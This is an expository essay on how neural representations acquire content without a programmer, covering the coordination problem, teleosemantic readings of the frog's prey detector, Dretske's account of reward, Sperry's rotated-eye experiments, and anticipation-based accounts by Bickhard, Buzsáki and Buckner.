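# How mental representations acquire content without a programmer: situated and embodied accounts of neural representation

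## The problem of matching processing to meaning without a programmer

A mental representation is a state of a mind or nervous system that is about something else, such as a belief about icebergs, a memory of a face, or a pattern of firing in a rat's brain that stands for one corner of its cage. Most things are not about anything. People have thoughts about icebergs and the number 7, but neither is itself about anything, as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality*. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Franz Brentano, who revived the medieval term in the nineteenth century, held that no physical thing could have it, and philosophers who disagree still have to explain how one could.

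The question matters outside philosophy because psychologists and neuroscientists explain behaviour by supposing that the brain computes over representations. For example, they explain how a rat gets to its food by supposing that some of its neurons represent where it is and that the rest of its brain uses their firing to work out a route. This explanation works only if the brain processes each representation in a way that suits what it represents. A programmer arranges this match in a computer, but a brain has no programmer.

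### A program about dogs and cats

In *Situated Neural Representations*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2022) gives the example of a computer that draws inferences about animals. From "there is a dog" it may infer "there is a barking animal" but not "there is a meowing animal". From "there is a cat" it may infer the second but not the first.

Suppose the machine stores these sentences as single letters: D for the dog sentence, C for the cat sentence, B for the barking one and M for the meowing one. The program has two lines. If D is in memory, add B; if C is in memory, add M. A user sees a dog, types D, and gets B, which is true.

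The same code produces errors if we swap the meanings of D and C, so that D stands for "there is a cat" and C for "there is a dog", while B and M keep their meanings. A user who sees a cat types D, and the machine adds B as before, with the same line of code and the same voltages. The user has now gone from a true premise to a false conclusion, that a barking animal is there. Rewriting the two lines of code would fix this. So would swapping the meanings of B and M as well, because D would then lead from "cat" to "meowing animal". The inference fails because the code no longer matches the meanings of the letters, though neither is faulty on its own.

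In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) distinguishes the syntax of symbols like these from their semantics. Their syntax is the rules by which they move as meaningless markers in a self-contained game, and their semantics is the meanings that relate them to the outside world. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings made from fifteen different marks (the ten digits and five signs of arithmetic). On the usual reading, the strings are gibberish. Under a second pairing of marks with meanings, they look like equations but are all false, and under a third they are true equations. There are over a trillion such pairings, and most yield nonsense. If a fit between rules and meanings is that rare, a system that has one probably has it for a reason.

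A computer's processing matches the meanings of its symbols because a programmer made it do so. The programmer can see the letter D, knows independently what D is supposed to mean, and writes the line of code to fit that meaning. After that, "the semantics will take care of itself", as Haugeland put it, without anyone watching.

### Vehicle, content and the regress

A representation's *vehicle* is the physical state that carries it, such as the letter D in the machine's memory, ink on a page, or a pattern of neural firing. A representation's *content* is what it is about, or how it represents things as being. The same vehicle can have different contents for different users. Piccinini's example is the word "burro", which means butter to Italian speakers and donkey to Spanish speakers.

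Content that a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it in a certain way is *derived* content. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate it with an American soft-drink machine that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a US quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug triggers the same state, and the owner says that the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, it will still accept whatever it accepted before, including the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints struck on the same stock as US quarters and which an ordinary vending machine cannot tell apart from them. But people in Panama use the machine to collect quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

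Suppose that thoughts, like words, got their content from an interpreter. An interpreter interprets something by having thoughts about it, and those thoughts have content, which must also come from somewhere. If it comes from another interpreter, the same question arises again. Either the chain never ends, and nothing in it explains why there is any content at all, or some states have *original* content, which depends on no interpreter and no other contentful state. The argument does not show which states these are. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers disagree about this.

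Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction. He argues in the same piece that a remembered shopping list has exactly the same status as a list on paper, and that no content anywhere is more "real" than that. Jerry Fodor, John Searle, Fred Dretske and others hold instead that there is always a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not anyone could discover it. The two sides disagree about whether people differ in kind from the machine in Panama. Yet even Dennett needs an answer to the regress. If a remembered list's content is derived, it must come from something. If that source is, say, a history of selection with no content of its own, then the list's content is original by the definition above.

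### The coordination problem

A brain also has to process its states in ways that suit their contents, though this processing is seldom inference from one sentence to another. A house cat, for example, might have one pattern of firing for dogs and another for mice. The dog pattern should lead to flight and the mouse pattern to stalking. If the two connections were swapped, each pattern would still go with the same animal, but the cat would stalk dogs. In a normal cat the connections are right, although nobody checked what each pattern was about and wired it accordingly. The *coordination problem* is to explain how the processing of vehicles comes to fit their content when no programmer matches them.

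Piccinini doubts that some part of the brain could do the programmer's job, because such a mechanism would seem to need access to vehicles and contents independently of one another. A few more connections would give it access to the vehicles, but whatever reaches it from a dog comes through the eyes, ears and nose as more neural firing. The mechanism therefore has access only to more vehicles, never to the dog itself. If one of these further patterns is itself about dogs, then something must have made sure that the mechanism handles *that* pattern in a way that suits dogs, which is the original problem again. Haugeland describes an older version of this problem. Anyone who explains reasoning by an inner rule-applier that understands the thoughts it directs has put a little person (a homunculus) inside the head and left that person's thinking unexplained.

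Piccinini traces the problem to Fodor's book *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) summarises Fodor's earlier view that computational processes are sensitive only to the non-semantic properties of representations. They respond to the shape of the symbol D, so to speak, and never to dogs. In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor combined this view with the idea that content is a relation between states in the head and things in the world. Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) reconstructs the difficulty. Computations respond to what is internal to the system, but content is a relation to something external, and no internal property guarantees an external relation. Fodor remarks that it would be as though having ears guaranteed having siblings.

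Computation and content can then fail to match in two ways. The same content may have two vehicles, as when Oedipus had one mental symbol for Jocasta and another for his mother and failed to connect them. Or the same vehicle may have two contents, as the coin machine's state does in the United States and in Panama. Fodor responds that psychology can tolerate such exceptions if they are rare and unsystematic, because it needs only a reliable tie between computation and content. He compares this tie to the one between looking like a dollar bill and being one, which is very reliable because the police catch counterfeiters.

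Brook and Stainton complain that Fodor never identifies the mechanism that keeps processing matched to meaning. He argues that cases like that of Oedipus must be rare, because practical reasoning would be useless if they were common. That seems right, but it shows how badly creatures need the coordination without explaining what supplies it. The only candidate Brook and Stainton can think of is natural selection, which Fodor rules out by insisting that the mechanism be at work now, alongside the states it coordinates. One could reject that restriction and let a creature's ancestry explain the fit. If one accepts it, the explanation has to lie in something that happens while the creature is alive and using its representations.

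### Five companion problems

Piccinini lists the coordination problem as one of six problems of content. The regress argument raises another, the source of content. If some neural states have original content, they must get it from facts about them that are not facts about meaning, and theorists have not agreed on which facts.

A separate problem is how the content of a neural state could cause behavior. When Piccinini's dog Cinnamon licks his face, it is natural to explain this by saying that she has a neural state with the content that he is home. But the neural firing moves her tongue, and it seems it would do so whatever its content, just as D led to B under either dictionary. Content is a relation to something outside the head, which seems like the wrong kind of thing to move muscles.

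Another problem is determinacy, or what makes a signal represent one thing rather than another. Certain signals in a frog's nervous system enable it to detect and catch bugs. Theorists who agree on almost everything else disagree about whether these signals represent *fly*, *something small, dark and moving*, or *food*. If nothing settles which answer is right, a sceptic can argue that the signals have no content at all.

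The problem of distality is to explain why a neural state represents an object, its *distal* cause, and not one of the nearer, *proximal* causes between the object and the brain. A flower reflects light, the light excites the retina, and the retina sends signals along the optic nerve to the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and beyond. A neural state at the end of this chain correlates with every link, including the light on the retina, yet it represents the flower.

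The last problem is error. On a dark night, a person may mistake a horse for a cow because the horse triggers the state that cows normally trigger. This is *misrepresentation*, and many philosophers refuse to call anything a representation unless it can be wrong in this way. But if a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about a horse, and the person has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper is the *target*, which is what the person's state is supposed to represent on this occasion, and *cat* is the content. Error is a mismatch between the two. This account defines error but doesn't explain why the content is *cat* rather than *cat or blown paper*, which would make the state correct.

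Piccinini considers teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on biological function, the most successful existing approach. He thinks it at least partly solves the problems of the source of content, determinacy, distality and error, and that coordination and causal power are harder problems.

### Terms from neuroscience and situated cognition

In the thin sense used in these debates, a state carries *information* about a target if its occurrence raises the probability that the target is there, so that P(target | state) > P(target). Suppose a dog is in the yard 10 per cent of the time, and a certain neuron fires 80 per cent of the time when a dog is there and 10 per cent of the time when no dog is there. When the neuron fires, the probability of a dog rises from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. So the firing carries information about dogs, even though slightly more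 than half of it happens with no dog around. It also carries information about dog-shaped patterns on the retina and many other things. Information alone is therefore not content, because a state carries information about too many things and because information, unlike content, cannot be mistaken.

A *structural representation* is, roughly, an internal model that guides behaviour towards what it models. Piccinini defines it as a system with the function of possessing four features. It is partly isomorphic to its target, meaning that some relations among its parts mirror relations among the target's parts. Signals from the target activate it. It can guide behaviour with respect to the target. It can also be decoupled, which means it can continue to guide behaviour when no signals arrive from the target. A ship's radar plot illustrates these features, although its content is derived. The marks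 on the screen have the same layout as the vessels around the ship, echoes from those vessels update the marks, and the helmsman uses the marks to steer. When a squall hides a vessel, the plot can keep moving its mark according to the vessel's last known course and speed.

The word "function" in the definition allows for breakdown, since a damaged model still has the function it fails to perform. For Piccinini, a biological function is a stable contribution to an organism's goals, which he limits to survival, development, reproduction and helping others. He also holds that neural models of this kind can be more or less accurate, unlike sentences, which are true or false. He reports a widespread consensus that this is the notion of representation that neuroscience needs. That claim is probably too strong, because Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, find a marked lack of agreement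 about what "representation" means across the sciences that use the word.

When a person's eyes turn, the image of the room slides across the retinas, yet the room does not appear to move. Sensory input that an animal causes by its own movement is called *reafference*. If the eyes had been still, the same slide would have meant that the room was moving, so the nervous system needs some way to tell the two apart. It can use an *efference copy* (also called corollary discharge), which is a copy of the command to the muscles that is sent to other parts of the nervous system. Because a command to the eye muscles does not specify what the retina will receive, the nervous system also needs a *forward model*, an internal process that predicts the sensory results of the command. Any input that the forward model does not predict may then be due to something that happened in the world.

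*Situated* accounts of cognition hold that it depends on more than the brain. They describe cognition with four adjectives whose meanings vary between authors. Piccinini calls cognition *embodied* if it involves a tight two-way coupling between nervous system and body, and *embedded* if that coupling also includes the environment. It is *enactive* if cognitive states and the body and its surroundings alter each other continuously and in real time. It is *affective* if internal signals evaluate how things stand for the organism and move it to select actions that meet its needs. These definitions all allow for representation. Some advocates of situated cognition, including Evan Thompson, define their terms to exclude it, but Piccinini does not follow them because he thinks such definitions beg the question.

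## The frog's prey detector: content from evolution and from reward

Philosophers who argue about what an animal's neural signals represent often begin with the frog recordings reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) wanted to learn what the optic nerve carries from a leopard frog's eye to its brain. A frog on land hunts by sight and chooses its food by size and movement alone. It will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

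### From the eye to the tongue

Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues used things that a frog might eat or flee from, as well as plain shapes. They exposed either the optic nerve or the part of the brain where it ends, and recorded from the nerve fibres with a fine metal electrode. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and the experimenters moved small objects over it with a magnet on the outside.

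Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. Some respond to sharp edges, whether moving or still, some only to moving edges, and some to dimming light. The fourth kind, which made the paper famous among philosophers, responds to small, dark, rounded things. They named these fibres net convexity detectors, but admitted they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

Each of these bug-detector fibres responds to a patch of the visual field, typically about 7 degrees wide. It fires when a dark object 3 degrees wide or less passes through the patch, and more strongly if the object moves in jerks. If the object stops inside the patch, the fibre keeps firing. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large object, so a dark square 8 degrees wide produces no response when it enters side first but a good one when it enters corner first. Objects lighter than their background have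 almost no effect. In one test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

The fibres end in the optic tectum, a visual centre in the roof of the midbrain. Each kind of fibre ends in its own layer, and each layer forms a continuous map of the retina. A fly's position in the visual field therefore determines which part of the map becomes active. Deeper cells in the tectum receive these signals and send their own to the circuits that turn the frog's body and flick out its tongue.

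The frogs in this experiment lay still, so the recordings show what excites the fibres but not how the fibres affect a frog's behaviour. The evidence that they guide the snap is that they respond to the same things that frogs leap at. In toads, biologists place the recognition of prey one stage later, in a class of cells within the tectum. Philosophers tend to speak of "the frog's signal" without specifying the stage, which matters little because the same question about content arises at either one.

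### Selection in place of a programmer

A frog's bug signal makes it snap, and a large looming shadow makes it leap for cover. If the two connections were swapped, the frog would flee from flies and snap at herons. So the frog faces the same coordination problem as the house cat.

Teleosemantics bases content on biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relevant functions belong to the systems that produce or use a representation, and a system's function is usually what natural selection favoured it for doing. Among the ancestors of today's frogs, the connections between eye, tectum and muscle varied slightly from one animal to the next, and offspring inherited some of these variations. Frogs that snapped when a bug was in reach ate better and left more descendants than frogs that did something else. After many generations, nearly all frogs had wiring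 that made them snap at bugs within reach.

This account avoids the difficulty Piccinini raises for an inner programmer, which could never check a signal against the fly itself. Selection needs no such check because it acts on the outcome of the whole chain, from the fly through the nerve and tongue to the stomach. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry regardless of what its neurons are doing.

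But selection works on populations, over generations. It explains why frogs have wiring that suits their world, although it doesn't adjust a particular frog's wiring while the frog hunts. Selection is therefore not the kind of mechanism Fodor wanted, which would operate alongside the states it coordinates.

### Food, or a small, dark, moving thing

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both accept accounts in which the signal gets its content from this history, but they disagree about what that content is. If such an account is right, we should be able to work out the content from the history.

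Millikan explains a signal's content in terms of whatever uses the signal. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run up trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the *producer* of the signal and the monkey that responds is its *consumer*. Running up a tree is a good way to survive a leopard, so the first call represents a leopard. On this account, a signal generally represents the circumstance in which the consumer's response would serve its purpose.

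In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue, and its function is to get food into the stomach. To find the signal's content, we ask what had to be in front of an ancestral frog for the snap to help it. Usually the thing was small, dark and moving, but the snap helped because the thing was food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore represents food at a certain place, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

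A critic can reply that most small, dark, moving things where frogs hunt are insects, so a signal that represented only a small, dark, moving thing would explain the frogs' success equally well. Millikan answers that this explanation is statistical, whereas the theory requires a causal one. A pellet can be as dark as a fly and move in the same way, but it doesn't nourish the frog.

Neander bases the content of the frog's signal on the mechanism that produces it. A detector has the function of responding to something, and it can respond only to what causally affects it. Cells in the retina can respond to size, contrast and movement because these affect the light that reaches them, but whether a thing is nutritious makes no difference to that light. Selection therefore favoured frogs whose detectors fired *because* something small, dark and moving was in view, and Neander concludes that the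 signal represents something small, dark and moving. The signal was useful because such things were generally food.

The choice of content affects whether a toad's response counts as a mistake. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander explains that a toad normally starts hunting when it sees an elongated object of roughly the right size moving in the direction of its length, as a crawling worm does. If an experimenter pulls a strip of cardboard lengthwise past the toad, the prey-recognition cells in its tectum fire. The toad has made a mistake if this firing represents food, but it is right if the firing represents something worm-like, since the cardboard is moving as a worm would.

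Suppose a toad has brain damage, and its cells fire when someone moves a stunned cricket sideways past it. Since a cricket is food, the toad is right if the firing represents food, but wrong if it represents something worm-like.

The damaged toad helps Neander's case. A biologist would want to say that its detector has gone wrong, and that a healthy toad's detector is working normally when cardboard sets it off, and Neander's choice of content agrees with both judgments. But a device can work normally and still be in error, as when burnt toast sets off a working smoke alarm and there is no fire. Millikan distinguishes a mechanism that malfunctions from one that fails because conditions are unfavourable, so she can say that a healthy frog misrepresents a pellet.

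Each theory has a drawback. Neander's implies that a frog can fill its stomach with pellets without misrepresenting anything, and Millikan's implies that the signal represents a property the frog's eye cannot detect.

Millikan's and Neander's accounts also leave different amounts of coordination between the signal's content and its use to explain. Millikan defines the content by what the signal's consumer needs, so it can hardly fail to suit the signal's normal use. One could object that this makes the fit true by definition, but selection still has to explain why there are frogs whose snapping gets them fed. For Neander, whether snapping is a good response to small, dark, moving things is a separate question, and the answer depends on the pond. If someone filled the pond with drifting, inedible pellets, the signal would keep its content but snapping would become a bad response.

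### Whether the frog's signal has one content

Fodor thought that we could not use history to choose between such readings. Where there are no pellets, a signal for food and a signal for food-or-pellets produce the same snaps, so frogs with either would do equally well. Some philosophers accept this indeterminacy for simple creatures. Bergman (2021) argues that it could be a real feature of some representations, and that teleosemantics can accommodate it, much as we accept vague words. Others seek a single content. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, revises teleosemantics with the aim of providing one, and Withrington (2024) argues in *Frogs recognize prey* that the content is prey. Egan holds that theorists choose a content to suit their explanatory purposes.

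In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan had already granted that what selection has selected for is often indeterminate or vague, but argued that the vagueness is local. For instance, the frog's signal may be indeterminate between *fly* and *food*, yet there is no chance that it represents herons or lily pads. In *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), Millikan objected to the way philosophers had used the case. Many had assumed that teleosemantics is plausible only if it gives a determinate content for the signal in the frog's optic nerve. In Millikan's view, the large literature that followed has repeated mistakes about how the theory works and left a simplistic picture of it.

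The dispute is less important to the coordination problem than its fame suggests, because Millikan and Neander both think that selection explains why the signal makes the frog snap, even though they disagree about what the signal represents. A sceptic about all content could argue that this indeterminacy leaves the signal with no content, but would have to explain why having several closely related candidate contents is no better than having none.

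### Wiring by reward

Animals also learn what to do, and selection cannot have fixed in advance every connection an animal will need. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that reward gives learned representations their content, as selection does for the frog's. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) sets out Dretske's theory and its difficulties.

Suppose a young bird has not yet learned what to peck at. One of its neural states, N, tends to occur when there is a fly in front of the bird, but N does not yet control any movement. In Dretske's terms, N *indicates* flies. The bird pecks at many things, and when it happens to peck while N is active, it gets a fly. This reward strengthens the connection between N and pecking until N alone can set off a peck. Reward has *recruited* N to control the movement because N indicated flies. A state that occurred at random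 would have led to few rewards, and the bird would not have learned to act on it. Dretske concludes that N has acquired the function of indicating flies and therefore represents them.

Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off a movement at a particular moment, as when a fly passes, N occurs and the bird pecks. A *structuring cause* explains why the bird is organised so that N leads to pecking rather than, say, singing. In the program about dogs and cats, the triggering cause of B's appearance is that someone typed D, and the structuring cause is that a programmer wrote the line linking D to B. In the bird, the structuring cause is a history of reward within its own lifetime instead of a programmer's work.

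Dretske also uses this distinction to explain how content could cause behaviour. The firing moves the beak, but it can do so only because of what it indicated when the bird was learning. This explains why the bird has its wiring. It is less clear that the content influences today's peck, since the same wiring would produce the same peck if flies had since died out.

Dretske does not extend this explanation to instinct. A frog's genes would connect its bug detectors to its tongue even if that frog had never encountered a bug. So for Dretske, what the detectors indicate helps explain why there are frogs of this kind, but not why *this* frog snaps.

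The theory has trouble explaining error. Dretske at first held that N indicates flies only if P(fly | N) = 1, which means that N never occurs without a fly. If this was true while the bird was learning, N represents flies, and the bird makes a mistake if a drifting seed husk later triggers N. But if a husk triggered N even once during the learning, N indicated only *fly or husk*, and a later peck at a husk is not a mistake. Dretske can therefore count a peck as a mistake only if he specifies when learning ended.

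Buckner argues that this picture of learning is unrealistic. Animals make mistakes throughout their training, and studies of human experts show people improving over decades. Suppose we say that the bird finished learning on Monday. On Tuesday it pecks at a husk and gets nothing, which weakens the connection a little, just as it would have on Sunday, so the bird is still learning. We have no better reason to say that learning ended on one day than on the next, yet whether the bird was wrong depends on which day we choose.

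Dretske later required only a weaker correlation, which allows errors during learning but reopens the question of what N represents. Suppose N occurs 100 times while the bird learns. Houseflies cause it 80 times, other edible flies 10 times and husks 10 times. Then P(housefly | N) = 0.8, P(fly | N) = 0.9 and P(small, dark, moving speck | N) = 1. All three are candidates for what N indicated. The speck has the highest correlation with N, but if N represented specks, a peck at a husk would be correct.

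We could choose *fly* because flies supplied the reward. Millikan reasons similarly about the frog, and Neander could again object that the bird's eye responds to specks. So reward may well explain how an animal's processing comes to suit its surroundings, but it does not settle the content any better than selection does. To solve this, Buckner proposes basing content on how an animal detects and corrects its errors.

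### Sperry's rotated eyes

An experiment can test whether a frog's aim depends on inheritance or on reward. In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry operated on newts and frogs, rotating an eye 180 degrees in its socket and letting it heal in that position. He left the optic nerve intact in some animals, while in others he also cut it and waited for it to grow back, as it does in amphibians. Because these animals' eyes face sideways, a half-turn swaps up with down and front with back.

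When Sperry held a lure above a frog with rotated eyes, the frog struck downwards, and when he held the lure in front, it turned towards the rear. The animals kept making these errors for as long as he observed them. Those with cut nerves regained their sight, but it too was upside down and back to front. If the animals had learned their aim from results, it should have improved, and the regrowing nerves should have ended up with whatever connections proved useful. Sperry inferred instead that the fibres had grown back to their old places in the brain, whether or not this helped the animal.

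Lettvin and colleagues confirmed this with electrodes. They cut one optic nerve in each of a few frogs, without turning the eye, and mapped the tectum about three months later. Fibres run through the optic nerve in a thoroughly scrambled order, but they had grown back to the regions where they originally ended, and each of the four kinds had returned to its own layer. The new map was blurred, though no fibres had gone to a seriously wrong place. In one frog, a single point in the tectum received signals from an area about 30 degrees wide, instead of the normal 15 or so.

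Sperry's rotation of the frog's eye had the same effect as swapping the meanings of D and C in the program. Tectal cells that used to fire for a fly above the frog now fire for a fly below it, and the rest of the brain processes their signals as before. A programmer would notice the bad results and rewrite the code, but nothing in the frog's brain uses its repeated misses to correct its aim. Selection matched the aim to the eye in ancestors whose eyes all sat the same way up, so frogs didn't need a mechanism for coping with a rotated eye. The inherited wiring therefore aims the strike correctly only while the frog's body resembles its ancestors' bodies. These experiments tested only the direction of the strike, so they don't show that frogs learn nothing from reward.

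The rotated frog is also a clearer case of misrepresentation than the frog that swallows a pellet. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which a person wearing prisms that flip the image entering the eyes reaches left for something on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. The same is true of the frog, because each position of the fly still activates its own part of the tectal map, and a scientist who knew about the operation could use the map to work out where the fly was. If the content of the frog's signal were simply the information it carries, the frog would be representing the fly's position correctly and then striking the wrong way.

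The signal is better described by its history. In ancestral frogs, activity in these cells guided the tongue to food above the head, and selection shaped the cells to respond to things there. So Millikan and Neander can agree that the signal represents something as above the frog, even though they disagree about what that something is. When the fly is below the frog, the signal represents it as above, and the frog then does what would have been sensible if the fly had been there.

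An experimenter can see this error, but it does not change what the frog does next. People who wear such prisms also miss at first, but their aim improves with practice. Their brains must have some way of using a miss to correct the next reach, which the frog's brain seems to lack.

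## Content from anticipation and error: Bickhard, Buzsáki and Buckner

The frog with rotated eyes keeps missing its target, and only the experimenter can see why. Mark Bickhard, György Buzsáki and Cameron Buckner each argue that at least some content depends on the animal's own way of finding out whether it was right. The animal acts or predicts, and what happens next either fits its expectation or doesn't. If they are right, processing comes to fit content partly through the kind of mechanism Fodor wanted, one that operates during the animal's life.

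### Why codes cannot come first

In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, argues that the most basic representations cannot be codes, because codes get their content from other representations. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for the letter S, but only to someone who already knows the dots, the letter and the pairing between them.

This resembles the regress of interpreters, but Bickhard applies it to natural correlations as well as to conventions. Physicists count neutrinos in a mine to learn about fusion in the sun. The count correlates naturally with the fusion, but it encodes the fusion only for people who already know about both and how they are connected. Bickhard thinks the same is true of firing in the optic nerve. The firing correlates with an object in view, the light on the retina and a chain of earlier causes going back to the Big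 Bang, and nothing in it singles out one of these as what the firing represents.

The weakest premise here is that a natural correlation can carry content only for someone who knows about it. Millikan and Dretske would reject it. Without physicists, the neutrino count guides nothing, whereas the frog's signal guides its tongue even if the frog knows nothing about signals. Bickhard replies that their theories make content depend on history, which the animal cannot consult. A frog that snaps at a pebble cannot compare the pebble with whatever fed its ancestors, so the snap is a mistake for an observer who knows the history but not for the frog.

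Bickhard also objects to basing function on history. If a lion popped into existence, identical molecule for molecule to one in the zoo, it would have no ancestors. On a historical account, its heart would therefore have no function, although it would pump blood just as well. Bickhard instead defines function by what a process contributes now to keeping a system going. A candle flame, for example, helps sustain itself by melting wax and drawing in fresh air. A heart likewise has a function because it helps keep the animal alive, whatever its history.

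### An error the animal can detect

According to Bickhard, a theory of representation must explain how an animal could sometimes detect that its own representations are wrong. He calls this *system-detectable error* and argues that no animal could learn from its mistakes without it. An old sceptical argument seems to show that such detection is impossible, because an animal would have to step outside itself to compare its representations with the world. Bickhard's solution is to base content on what the animal anticipates will happen to it next, which it can check from the inside.

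He illustrates this with a frog whose visual system goes into one internal state when a fly is in reach and into another when there is the shadow of a hawk. For Bickhard, these states put the frog in *contact* with its surroundings, but they have no content and so do not yet represent anything.

The fly state then sets up an indication that the frog can now flick its tongue and eat. The shadow state sets up an indication that the frog can jump into the water. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard compares an indication to a pointer in a computer program, which can pick out a subroutine without running it. The frog needs something like this because it has to choose between the two actions before it performs either.

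Each indication also includes an expected outcome. This outcome has to be a state of the frog itself, such as the state that normally follows swallowing. If it were an event in the pond, the frog would have to represent that event, and Bickhard would be explaining representation by assuming it. When the frog flicks its tongue, the indication was true if the expected state follows and false if some other state does. A mismatch occurs inside the frog, so it can affect what the frog's brain does next.

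The indication represents the surroundings as ones in which flicking will lead to the expected state. The frog doesn't list the conditions that would make this true, but its readiness to flick presupposes them. Bickhard therefore says that the frog represents a chance to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives a human example in *What is computational neuroscience?*. Brette suggests that when you hear where a sound comes from, you expect a certain eye movement to bring the source into the centre of your vision. You don't seem to represent an angle, which would have to be in degrees or radians. Brette adds that Bickhard's theory is abstract and leaves open how a brain would carry it out. For example, it refers to the state in which an interaction ends, but a brain is always active and has no obvious end states.

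Bickhard's theory changes the coordination problem. An indication that flicking is possible is about flicking, so it can hardly be unsuited to guiding a flick. But the theory must still explain why flies set up this indication and lily pads don't. Bickhard appeals to variation and selection, both in evolution and in learning. Animals try out connections and lose those that lead to failed anticipations.

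The frog is an awkward example for Bickhard, however. Sperry's frogs never corrected their aim, and Fodor remarked that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, accept that frogs may be unable to detect this kind of failure. Bickhard could reply that the failure only has to be *available* to the frog's brain. But if the failure never changes what the frog does, it is hard to see why it is an error for the frog and not just for the observer, which is the complaint Bickhard himself made about Millikan.

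### Buzsáki's second opinion

Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, came to a similar view after decades of recording from rats' brains. In a standard vision experiment, a scientist shows an animal a shape and finds neurons that fire in response. The scientist can say that the firing represents the shape only because he or she observes both, while the rest of the animal's brain receives only the firing. Buzsáki argues in *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World* (Scientific American, 2022) that changes in firing are therefore meaningful only to the experimenter, unless the brain can compare them with something else.

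Buzsáki thinks that only action can give the brain something to compare its sensory signals with, which he calls a "second opinion". Visual areas can use the corollary discharge, a copy of the motor command sent from motor areas, to tell which changes the animal itself caused. You can test this by covering one eye and gently pressing the side of the other with a fingertip, about three times a second. The page appears to move because your finger is moving the eye without the usual motor command. It stays still when you move your eyes normally to read.

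Buzsáki also thinks the brain generates a huge stock of firing patterns by itself, like a dictionary of nonsense words. A pattern acquires meaning when it leads to an action that benefits the animal, so he sees learning mostly as matching existing patterns to events. By contrast, the neural state in Dretske's bird indicated flies before it controlled any movement, and reward then connected the state to the movement.

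Buzsáki gives the example of an infant who says "te-te" and gets a teddy bear from a parent. The example doesn't show how content could arise without an interpreter, because the parent already knows what a teddy bear is and chooses what the sound will mean. An animal that gets food through a chance movement would be a better example.

His main evidence comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain important for memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when a rat is in a particular place. In 2008, Eva Pastalkova and Buzsáki taught rats to find water in a maze by turning left on one trip and right on the next. Before each trip, the rat had to run in a wheel for 15 seconds. If these neurons simply represented places, a few of them should have fired the whole time the rat was in the wheel, because it stayed in one place.

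None of the hundreds of neurons they recorded did so. Instead, many neurons each fired briefly in a continuous sequence. The sequence before a left turn differed from the one before a right turn, so the experimenters could predict the rat's choice as soon as it entered the wheel. Buzsáki also cites bursts of activity that occur when a rat rests after exploring a maze. Each burst repeats, in about a tenth of a second, a firing sequence that took several seconds in the maze. Disrupting these bursts seriously impairs memory.

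These results are good evidence that the hippocampus can produce useful sequences when nothing in the surroundings is driving them. But the rats had already learned the maze, so the results don't show that the sequences began as nonsense and gained meaning through action.

The corollary discharge that provides the second opinion is also neural firing, so it gives the brain no more direct access to a flower than the visual signal does. Piccinini's objection to an inner programmer seems to apply here too. Buzsáki's best reply is that a motor command, unlike a visual signal, changes something. The same push has different sensory results against a flower than against a stone, so the brain can test its patterns against the world without having a separate view of it. But many descriptions of the world will fit the result of any one test, and Buzsáki's account doesn't settle which of them gives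 the pattern's content.

### Where learning is heading

Buckner does offer a rule for choosing the content. He had objected to Dretske that learning has no definite end, so we cannot fix a state's content by what it indicated while the animal was learning. He proposes that we look instead at what the state would come to indicate with further learning.

Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" This was a mistake only if her state meant *cat* and not *cat or tiger*. Dretske's theory has trouble explaining why it would mean *cat*, because she had never been any better at telling cats from tigers. But she will almost certainly learn to tell them apart, as other children do, and the state she now applies to both will come to respond more reliably to cats. Buckner concludes that it already means *cat*.

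Suppose that a representation N currently responds to a set of features F, such as fur, whiskers and a tail, in an environment E. Its content is the property F+ that N would probably come to indicate better if properly functioning error-correction learning revised it in E. The learning need not finish or even take place, as long as any revision would probably go in that direction.

Buckner explains this kind of learning with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that receives sensory information from other brain areas and predicts what it will receive next. It compares the prediction with what arrives and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference, so it needs no teacher to supply the right answers. Because it has fewer internal units than inputs, it cannot memorise everything. It therefore groups situations that lead to the same results and separates those that lead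 to different ones. William James described something similar in how he learned to tell claret from Burgundy, which at first had tasted almost identical to him.

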